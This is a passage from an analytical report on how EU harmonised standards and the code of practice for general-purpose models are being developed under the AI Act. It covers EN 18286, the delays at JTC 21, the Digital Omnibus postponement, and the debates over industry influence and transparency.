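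The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a company assess its own biometric system, such as facial recognition, if it has fully applied the relevant cited standards. Otherwise, the company must bring in an independent assessor. A finished standard can therefore reduce outside scrutiny, so its quality matters.

Companies don't have to use any of these standards, because the Act lets them show compliance in some other way.

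The Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules).

### What Article 17 requires and what EN 18286 adds

Quality management was the first of the ten areas to get a standard. Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to run a documented quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. It lists 13 things this must include, such as a strategy for complying with the law and procedures for designing and testing the AI system, managing data, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. The provider must also say which managers and staff are responsible for what. But Article 17 is about a page long and doesn't explain what a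 good procedure looks like.

EN 18286 is supposed to supply that explanation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes a standard that gives organisations in any sector requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) adds that the company must keep improving the system. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the standard addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, and translates legal requirements into verifiable processes. A cited standard also has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, so a company can see which duties the standard covers.

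The duty to report serious incidents illustrates this kind of translation. Under the Act, a provider must normally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If an update caused the hiring software to reject every applicant over 60 and nobody noticed for a month, a company with a working procedure would already have decided who receives complaints, who judges whether one amounts to a serious incident, who contacts the regulator and where staff record all of this. An assessor can check these arrangements before anything goes wrong.

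An assessor could check every requirement in EN 18286 without finding out how often the software discriminates, because EN 18286 is a process standard, like ISO/IEC 42001. The committee could hardly have written any other kind, since Article 17 is about how a company runs its work. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, though, favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on the company's competence or resources. The standards for accuracy and robustness will be a better test of whether a European committee can agree on how well an AI system has to perform.

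### Why ISO/IEC 42001 didn't qualify

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard in full as a European one, and according to the Commission's guidance, European work relies on international standards where possible. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for Article 17 because companies were already getting certified to it and adopting it would have saved JTC 21 a lot of work.

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. It told the Ombudsman that the standard and the Act have "foundational differences" in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

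ISO's management standards define risk roughly as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the hiring software had a rare fault that rejected a few disabled applicants each year, the company's business might hardly suffer, but the fault would clearly be a risk under the Act. The chance that a product launch in Spain will fail is a risk to the company but is not a risk under the Act.

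This contrast slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 can do, because a company that honestly carried out the impact assessment it requires would probably find the fault. But the company would then judge the fault against its own criteria. The ISO/IEC 42001 management system helps an organisation pursue its objectives responsibly, while the Article 17 system is meant to ensure that a product meets legal requirements, whether or not this suits the company.

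The certificates that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic announced therefore give neither company a presumption of conformity. The decision also shows that the Commission was willing to reject the most prominent international AI standard on substantive grounds, even though JTC 21 was already short of time and had to write a new one.

### How the standards fell behind

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years, until 30 April 2025, to deliver the standards. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies would have had over a year to prepare.

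In February 2025 the Commission had about a dozen officials compare all the drafts with the checklist it uses for finished standards. They checked, for example, whether each draft was consistent with EU law, left room for arbitrary choices and described tests that other people could reproduce. The main problems they found concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These were serious problems to find two months before a deadline. If a standard on human oversight relies on the one on risk management, for instance, the committee can't easily finish either until it has decided what each should cover.

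CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and then a later target of August 2025. In October their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures, to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would still see these drafts and make final comments before the public enquiry. Any draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote.

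CEN and CENELEC said that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups, and that the measures balanced speed with inclusiveness. But there are good grounds for objecting. The decision gave a few people control over the wording of six drafts, and so most of the influence over them. Without a formal vote, national bodies also lose their chance to reject the finished text. When a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so a consumer group could point out a real fault, see the committee publish the standard anyway and wait years for a correction while companies relied on the faulty version. The Commission can still refuse to cite such a standard, but that would cause further delay.

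### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

By autumn 2025 it was clear that most of the standards wouldn't be ready for August 2026. In November the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start only once it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, or by a set deadline at the latest. This would have tied the law's timing to the committee's progress. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

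The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for the listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original 2026 deadline. Its preamble gives as reasons the delayed standards, delays in setting up national authorities and the lack of guidance.

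The postponement will have effects after 2027 because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. According to the Omnibus preamble, once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The hiring company could release its software in November 2027 and qualify for this exemption. Many AI systems will eventually lose the exemption because they change often, but the postponement gave companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

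Legislators also changed some of the Act's obligations. The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had allowed only for the smallest firms. The Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write similar safety requirements into the separate law on machines. The Omnibus also calls on the Commission to request more standards, which are supposed to build on the already late AI standards, for companies that have to comply with both the AI Act and older product laws.

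### The first citation and what remains

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026, four days after the date on the Omnibus. The draft for public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is from October 2025, so the last stage took about nine months. The Commission then cited the standard in an implementing decision, and it took effect on 14 October 2026.

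EN 18286 went from adoption to legal effect in three months. That was quick, as the Commission's part of the citation process took an average of 0.9 years, falling to 0.7 years in 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC figures. The presumption of conformity has little practical value yet, because the duties it helps companies meet don't start until December 2027. But a company can now build its quality management system without guessing what the Commission will accept.

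EN 18286 covers only quality management. When it was published, JTC 21 was still preparing the standards for the other areas and aimed to finish them by the end of 2026. If they appear in December and the Commission takes the 2026 average time to cite them, they will gain legal effect in about September 2027, less than three months before the duties begin. If the Commission works as fast as it did on EN 18286, companies will have about eight months. Further delay, or a refusal to cite one of the harder standards, would give companies a strong argument for another postponement.

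### Documented causes and suspicions

EN 18286 wasn't late by the normal pace of European standards. It took just under three and a half years, while the average time from request to citation was 6.1 years in 2024, according to a Commission evaluation cited by CEN-CENELEC. At that average pace, the AI standards would have arrived in mid-2029, three years after the duties were supposed to start. The original timetable was therefore unrealistic unless the committee worked much faster than usual, on a subject where much of the technical knowledge was still unsettled.

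The Commission is partly to blame for the delay. It requested standards while legislators were still negotiating the Act, so the experts began work without knowing exactly which requirements they had to meet. The request that matched the final law arrived after the first deadline had passed. The decision on ISO/IEC 42001 was probably right, but it created more work. JTC 21 also had to reach consensus in a process that CEN and CENELEC describe as the most widely attended in European AI standardisation. Newcomers may have reopened nearly settled questions, as Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said happened at ISO.

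The known causes seem sufficient to explain the delay, but nobody outside the process can rule out that companies slowed the work on purpose. They had a motive, since each month without standards made a postponement more likely, and many of them wanted one. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. That request doesn't show that companies caused delays inside the committee. Showing that would require finding a pattern in the committee's records, such as employees of the same few firms repeatedly reopening agreed text. CEN and CENELEC don't release their working documents to outsiders, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it must refuse access to them as well.

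Companies that believe a legal deadline is fixed want the standards early, because otherwise they will have to comply without them. If they think the deadline might move, those that dislike the law have less reason to hurry. Before 2026, companies could only guess whether the deadline would hold. Now they know that the EU postponed the duties once because the standards were late, so they have less reason to expect the next deadline to hold.

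### Who controlled the outcome

On paper, the Commission had a great deal of control. It had nearly all the tools Hennessy and Mügge describe, from legal conditions to persuasion. It decided which requirements the standards should cover and set the deadlines. CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months on their progress and on whether small firms and civil society could take part effectively. Seven officials were observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit of the Commission's AI Office that supervises how the Act is put into practice. They could attend meetings, review drafts and explain the law, but they couldn't vote and didn't write the text.

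The Commission's power to refuse citation gives these officials most of their influence. A committee that ignores an observer's legal objection may spend a year finishing a standard that the Commission then refuses to cite. The Commission says this happened often in other fields when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards. The courts have also pushed it to check standards more carefully. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies write them. The Commission later revised its template for requests and its guidance on when to cite a standard. These revisions were reasonable, but more careful checks take time.

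Even after the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it doesn't fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This might help a safety organisation that lost an argument in the committee but could persuade one of the 27 governments to take up its case.

None of these tools can make a committee finish a standard, a problem that common specifications are meant to address. These are technical rules that the 2024 Act lets the Commission write itself if the standards bodies miss a deadline or deliver something inadequate, provided that no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable time. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC had already missed the deadline when the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power.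 It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its review.

The Commission said it valued the expertise and consensus that a committee provides. It may also have lacked the staff to write the rules itself, since reviewing drafts took a dozen officials and writing rules in ten technical areas from scratch would have taken far more. A fallback that the Commission can't or won't use puts little pressure on a committee, so advocates who want this kind of law to work should probably pay as much attention to the regulator's technical staff as to the wording of its powers.

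The Commission had a veto over the content of the standards, and it used its judgement on ISO/IEC 42001 to change what JTC 21 wrote. JTC 21 chose the wording, and the timing depended mostly on how fast it worked. This influence over timing proved to be the committee's most important source of power, whether or not anyone there wanted to use it. A committee can't amend a statute, but it can delay one by working slowly if legislators aren't willing to enforce the statute without its standards.

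The committee's lateness doesn't by itself explain the postponement, which Parliament and the member states chose. The duties didn't legally depend on the standards, and Article 17 even requires companies to record how they will comply where no harmonised standard covers a requirement. The EU could have let the duties begin in August 2026 and told regulators to be lenient for the first year with companies that made a serious effort. There were sensible arguments against this, because small companies would have struggled to work out what the Act meant without the lawyers that large ones could pay for, and regulators in different countries might have reached different conclusions.

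The AI Act's delay suggests that a group that wants binding rules should work on both statutes and standards. A group that had worked only on the statute would have won a strong law, then seen its main duties delayed by 16 months for reasons that had little to do with its text. Working only on the standards would also have fallen short, because a standard needs a statute to give it legal effect.

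### The proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation

Other EU standards have been late too. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, notes that the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the EU's single market. On 6 October 2026, a week before the citation of EN 18286 took effect, the Commission proposed to replace the 2012 regulation that governs EU standard-setting. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, lists the 2012 regulation's weaknesses as uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, restricted access to them, and poor adaptation to fast-moving technology such as software.

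The Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. Under the proposal, it would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clarify when it can use common specifications as a backup. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that companies could also use a committee's interim outputs to help show compliance. This might have helped AI companies while the full standards were unfinished. Standards bodies would have new duties to include small firms, civil society and academics, and anyone could read standards developed under EU law free of charge. The Court of Justice had already ruled in 2024 that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the harmonised standards at issue in one case.

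Another change might affect CEN and CENELEC more. The Commission now sends its requests for standards to them or to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) describes binding deadlines, performance indicators and "alternative routes" that would let the Commission send some requests to other organisations. For AI, these could include faster bodies with more expertise in advanced systems, as Roberts and Ziosi recommended, but also an industry consortium funded by the companies themselves. Which kind of organisation got the work would depend largely on the conditions it had to meet before the Commission could choose it.

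Even the four-year target would have been too slow for the AI Act. Standards requested in May 2023 would have been due in May 2027, nine months after the high-risk duties were originally supposed to start. The proposal would shorten the typical delay, but legislators would still have to allow more time for standards or be prepared to enforce a law without them.

Supporters of reform disagree about who should control the standards system. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the business association SMEunited warned that the proposal risks reducing small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. In December, it and two other organisations used SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to ask for stronger representation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer organisation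 ANEC wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for deciding whether standards comply with EU law, with a permanent team to assess them, and argues that faster procedures mustn't make the process less inclusive.

The European Disability Forum would go much further. At a March 2026 hearing summarised in EESC's *Expert hearing* (2026), its representative argued that the EU shouldn't outsource these standards to the standardisation system. Instead, an accountable body with balanced membership would develop them, as the US Access Board, a federal agency, does for accessibility standards. This would make it clearer who is responsible for a bad standard, though a public body would need to recruit the technical experts that the Commission currently borrows from industry.

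Common specifications are controversial for the opposite reason. The Commission has separately proposed extending them to more product laws. Kommerskollegium, the Swedish government's trade agency, warns in *Common Specifications* that doing this before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty, and points to unresolved copyright questions. A stronger backup would have helped the Commission in 2025, when it had to choose between late standards and rules it wasn't prepared to write. But it would also let officials bypass the standards committees, and decisions might then be made without the advocates who had spent years earning a place on them.

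The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal (Legal 500, *Commercially Connected Shorts*, 2026), and they can change any part of it. They usually take more than a year to pass legislation of this kind, so JTC 21 will probably have to finish the remaining AI standards under the existing rules.

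## Who writes the European standards

JTC 21's slow progress helped postpone the AI Act's main duties, and the wording of its standards will decide much of what companies have to do when those duties begin. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. Under their code of conduct, participants also must not reveal one another's names or employers without consent when they repeat what they heard in a meeting. Outsiders who want to know how far industry controls the committee therefore depend on two counts of its members, which seem to contradict each other.

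### Two counts of one committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* that it had identified 143 people involved in JTC 21. It found most of them by searching LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name, and added a few from colleagues' posts and conference profiles. Of the 143, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, or 55% together. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

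The committee made the second count itself, through a questionnaire about members' nationality, gender and the interests they represented, which its task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no exact figures and didn't say how many people had answered. Only two months before the questionnaire, it had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

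Both counts could be accurate. The Commission said there were more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the LinkedIn search missed 57. The share of places held by companies and consultancies would then be between 39% and about 68%, depending on how many of those 57 worked for them.

The treatment of consultants could matter just as much. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with corporations, but a self-employed consultant might well choose "independent" on a questionnaire. Corporate employees alone make up 38% of the 143. Respondents may also have differed from non-respondents, since members who care about inclusiveness have more reason to complete a survey about it.

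Neither count measures influence or records whose amendments a group accepted. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. If JTC 21's working groups are similar, the employers of their few writers matter far more than the make-up of the full membership.

The LinkedIn figures give only limited support to the claim that American technology giants dominate the committee. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American ones. Roughly as many members came from civil society. The evidence that a few large companies have disproportionate influence comes mostly from interviews, several of them anonymous, conducted by a group that already opposed corporate lobbying. But the interviewees described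 specific methods, and some, including JTC 21's chair and a former consumer representative, spoke on the record.

### How one company gets several voices

Experts reach JTC 21 through a national standards body, and a company can join the body of any country where it has a branch. A German start-up can join DIN, the German body, and ask to be part of its delegation, but a multinational with offices in Berlin, Paris and Dublin can easily afford to join three bodies and try to place someone in each delegation. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, while most European companies had one.

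These employees can make one company's view look like broad agreement, because participants in meetings hear only a speaker's name and country. One experienced participant described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and make very similar points, then realising they all had the same manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen employees of one company in different delegations defend each other's comments.

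Some interviewees said that a company can also pay consultants to speak for it in countries where it has no office. A consultancy may instead simply want to learn the rules early so that it can sell advice on them, which would be fairly harmless. Consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly, so outsiders can't tell which is happening. Deloitte and EY each had several people on the committee, and there is no public way to check whether any of their clients had an interest in the text.

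Writing the first draft may shape a standard more than sending any number of extra delegates. A working group often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explained that companies with an internal policy on the subject can submit it and set the terms of the discussion. Suppose the group starts from a company's policy of testing its hiring software for bias once, before release. A trade union that wants a test every six months then has to propose a change and win consensus for it, whereas the company would have to argue openly for fewer tests if the group had started from the union's text. The company also saves money if its policy becomes the standard, because it already complies.

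Companies can gain the same advantage earlier, at ISO and IEC. European bodies are supposed to give priority to international standards that meet European needs. In late 2024, JTC 21's progress chart rated more than a third of its planned standards as highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Corporate employees had edited six of the seven international standards for which the chart named an editor. Consumer groups and trade unions with a place at JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend ISO/IEC meetings, so they may not see a text until others have agreed on most of it.

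But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that control of the first draft isn't always enough. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and also served as JTC 21's editor for quality management. One participant in both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard for the AI Act. The companies lost, even though they had a finished text and the committee was short of time. After an argument that reportedly took up more than a year, JTC 21 went through the document line by line and departed from it where the Act required.

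### Where extra delegates help

A company can change a draft without a vote by sending more employees to the working group, because the convenor judges when the experts have reached consensus. Suppose 20 people attend and one company's employee objects to a clause requiring companies to retest their hiring software every six months. The convenor can record the objection and move on. If four of the other attendees also work for that company and object, a quarter of the group is opposed, and the convenor will probably send the clause back for more work.

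Large numbers of employees are much less useful in a formal vote, where only national bodies vote. Packing a meeting can work when everyone present has a vote, as American steel producers showed in a dispute over electrical conduit. In JTC 21, ten employees in the German delegation share one German vote, and the delegation has to follow the German national committee's agreed position.

The votes of larger countries carry more weight. In a hypothetical vote among the 27 EU countries, a draft needs support from at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the total population. EU governments use similar thresholds for most laws. If the company persuaded Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia to vote against the draft, it would still pass by 22 votes to 5, because those five countries have little more than 1% of the population. If the company persuaded Germany, France and Italy, which have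 about 47%, the draft would fail even though 24 countries supported it. Extra employees therefore help in the vote only when they change a country's position, and they help most in large countries.

Companies also have a clear majority on the national committees whose membership Corporate Europe Observatory could check. More than half of the French AI committee's members came from industry and 4% from civil society. In the UK, which still takes part in European standardisation, two of the 89 committee members came from civil society. Companies had 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee, where Philips branches outnumbered civil society organisations. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation can't depart from the agreed national position, but they help to shape it and can choose how firmly to present it.

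JTC 21's most delayed drafts can now skip the formal vote, and a few more people in the working group could make a big difference to those drafts.

### What unions, consumer groups and small firms achieved

EU law guarantees a place in standard-setting to organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. They can attend meetings and comment on drafts but can't vote. All four organisations that the EU recognises for this purpose follow JTC 21, though the environmental one, ECOS, mostly monitors its work.

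Small Business Standards (SBS) has the most formal power. It provides the convenor of the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Since a convenor judges consensus, this position probably gives SBS more influence than several ordinary seats would. SBS may reduce the influence of the largest companies, but it still represents businesses. Small firms want clear rules that they can afford to follow, which won't always be the rules that protect people best.

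The trade union confederation ETUC was involved before drafting began. In 2022 it belonged to the group preparing for the Commission's first request for AI standards and drafted comments on the request, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*. ETUC and SBS then proposed the task group on inclusiveness, which started work in January 2023 with an ETUC representative as chair. The consumer organisation ANEC later provided a co-chair and has experts in every JTC 21 working group.

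The task group also helps to produce a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. The newsletter can include little about the drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and advises readers to contact their national standards body for details.

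Other participants include the children's rights group 5Rights, the network of equality bodies Equinet, and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines automated decisions. SaferAI, a French non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, has co-led work on the risk management standard. The standard covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, so it will have little direct effect on the models SaferAI worries about most. Its method for finding and reducing risks could still be used in later rules.

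It is much harder to name a clause that any of these groups changed. The best candidate is the definition of risk. A participant in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged ISO and IEC's definition at the international level. The problem came up only when JTC 21 had to apply the definition to a law, where it would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The change to the definition was important, but the participant didn't credit it to a particular organisation, and the Commission was also pressing for it. Civil society experts said they were making a positive difference. They may well be right, but they would probably think so anyway, and the public can't compare successive drafts to check.

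The EU pays for much of this work. According to the European Commission, in an average year SBS gets €1.65 million for specific activities, while ANEC gets €1.37 million towards its running costs, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. The total of about €4.2 million covers all fields of standardisation, not only AI. The Commission cites an evaluation which found that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory considers the funding often insufficient. Both may be right, because a grant can cover the meetings an organisation attends but not all those it would need to attend to keep up with a large company.

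AI safety groups don't belong to any of the four recognised categories, so they aren't entitled to these operating grants or to a guaranteed place. They can join a national body and ask to take part through its delegation, and EU programmes such as StandICT.eu help some individual experts with the cost. One non-profit participant needed nine months to get access to the documents. A safety group with only one expert should probably choose a large country, where persuading the national committee has the most effect on a vote, and a working group with few active drafters.

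### The objection that rights are not a technical question

Some critics think a standards committee is the wrong place to decide questions about people's rights, even if its membership were more representative. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this concern in 2021, soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards. The Paris academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell observed that the Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards as evidence that a product respects fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret what the Act's protections require.

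The problem is clearest where the Act uses a word that engineers can't define by themselves. Article 9 requires the risk remaining after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable". Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. Engineers can measure this gap and might be able to reduce it to one percentage point by rejecting more qualified applicants overall, but they can't calculate whether the company should do so. People normally expect a legislature or a court to answer such a question, because a technical committee has no particular authority to decide how much discrimination women should tolerate.

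A committee can avoid deciding what is acceptable by writing a process standard, but then the company decides, and Shrishak pointed out that the harm may remain. So the objection still applies even if the standard contains no controversial number.

The European Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who understand AI systems in detail, many of whom work for companies. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so a text written without them might be impossible to follow. The Commission adds that it reviews every standard before giving it legal effect, and that governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

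Expertise is a good reason to have company engineers on the committee, but it doesn't settle who should make choices about rights. In its review, the Commission can reject a standard that ignores discrimination, as it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for using the wrong idea of risk, but it says it can't interfere in technical content once a standard follows the law and the proper procedure. If the Act requires only that a risk be acceptable, an official checking the hiring standard against it won't find a figure that rules out a gap of four percentage points.

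Even so, EU and national laws against discrimination still apply to the company. A rejected applicant can sue under them even if the software followed the committee's standard, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act. Critics of standards also have to explain how legislators would do better, since a single maximum gap between groups written into the Act would hardly suit hiring, policing and medical devices alike.

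A sensible compromise would be for public authorities to decide how much risk is tolerable in each use, while committees work out how to test for it. The same division would suit catastrophic risks. A committee can describe how to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but a government should decide how often the model may do so before its developer must withhold it.

### What the courts decided and what remains secret

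Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as private documents. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued its supplier of crushed stone after the floors of a youth centre in Dublin cracked. The dispute depended partly on a European standard for the stone. The Court ruled that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it.

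In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards body, which sells them. In March 2024 the Court decided that the public interest in disclosure was overriding, because people should have free access to the law. The Commission accepts that it must therefore disclose standards that form part of EU law.

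But the Commission thinks a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the Journal has now cited EN 18286, so on its reading the Commission must disclose the text to anyone who asks. The Commission says the ruling doesn't cover earlier drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

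This distinction is reasonable in law, since a draft doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity. It is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to influence the standard, because the public enquiry comes late and outsiders who comment on the draft can't see which companies asked for a clause or what the alternatives were.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took these complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to make experts' employers public and require consultants to declare their clients. It also asked for published minutes and a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she notes that the standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary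 choices" as well as technical ones.

Anjinho also questioned the Commission's January 2025 claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. The claim seemed hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of their work. The Commission replied in February 2026, accepting that it was responsible for detailed monitoring but maintaining that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies.

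The Commission also said in its reply that it held no official statistics on how many of the experts represent industry. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Officials who attend the meetings presumably know many of the participants, but without official data it is hard to see how the Commission could monitor the balance of interests in much detail.

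The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that develop AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its expertise. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to disclosing them. A Microsoft engineer could contribute just as much if their employer were listed. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

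In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission again (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She said its reply had clarified how it monitors the work and what it had done to include more people, but that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss what legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

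On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She can embarrass the Commission but can't force it to comply, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The European Parliament and the member states could go further by adding a duty to publish each expert's employer and clients to the proposed Standardisation Regulation. Publishing this information would cost very little and would settle whether companies have a majority on the committee.

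## The EU code of practice for the largest AI models

JTC 21 writes standards for hiring software, medical devices and other high-risk systems. For the models behind chatbots, the AI Act relies on a code of practice that companies could choose to sign. The European Commission's AI Office organised the process, and independent experts wrote the code in about nine months, while JTC 21 needed more than three years for its first standard. The code also deals directly with catastrophic risks.

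### Why the Act uses a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators added a chapter on these models during the negotiations. The chapter's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before most of the Act was due to apply. Radel-Cormann (2025) explains in *Early application of the AI Act* that legislators chose the earlier date because the models were advancing and spreading fast. No European standard could have been ready by then. The Act required the AI Office to have a code ready by 2 May 2025, to serve until harmonised standards exist.

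Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, says that legislators left important protections to a voluntary code because companies lobbied successfully against binding duties in the final negotiations of December 2023. Both explanations could be true, since a code was faster to write than a standard and companies also preferred it to a stricter law.

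All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Only a few companies train models that large.

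The AI Office picked academics and other independent experts to chair four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who warns that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the essay with O'Keefe on standards for transformative AI, and Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the Oxford interview study. More than 1,000 interested parties applied to take part, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began.

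The chairs didn't need consensus, and participants had no vote on the text. A company could complain about a clause, and its main threat was to refuse to sign, but it couldn't hold up the draft by sending more employees to object.

### What signing does for a company

The Act lets companies rely on an approved code to demonstrate that they comply, and the Commission approved this one on 1 August 2025. However, signing the code doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity. If the AI Office doubts that a company protects its model well enough against theft, the company can show that it followed the code, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume that it complied with the Act.

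A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties by other adequate means. The Commission said it would mainly check whether signatories follow the code, so signing makes supervision more predictable. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, not the code. A signatory that skips an outside evaluation hasn't automatically broken the law, but it loses its easiest way to show that it complied.

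### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a framework explaining how it will assess and limit these risks, give the framework to the AI Office, and review it at least once a year.

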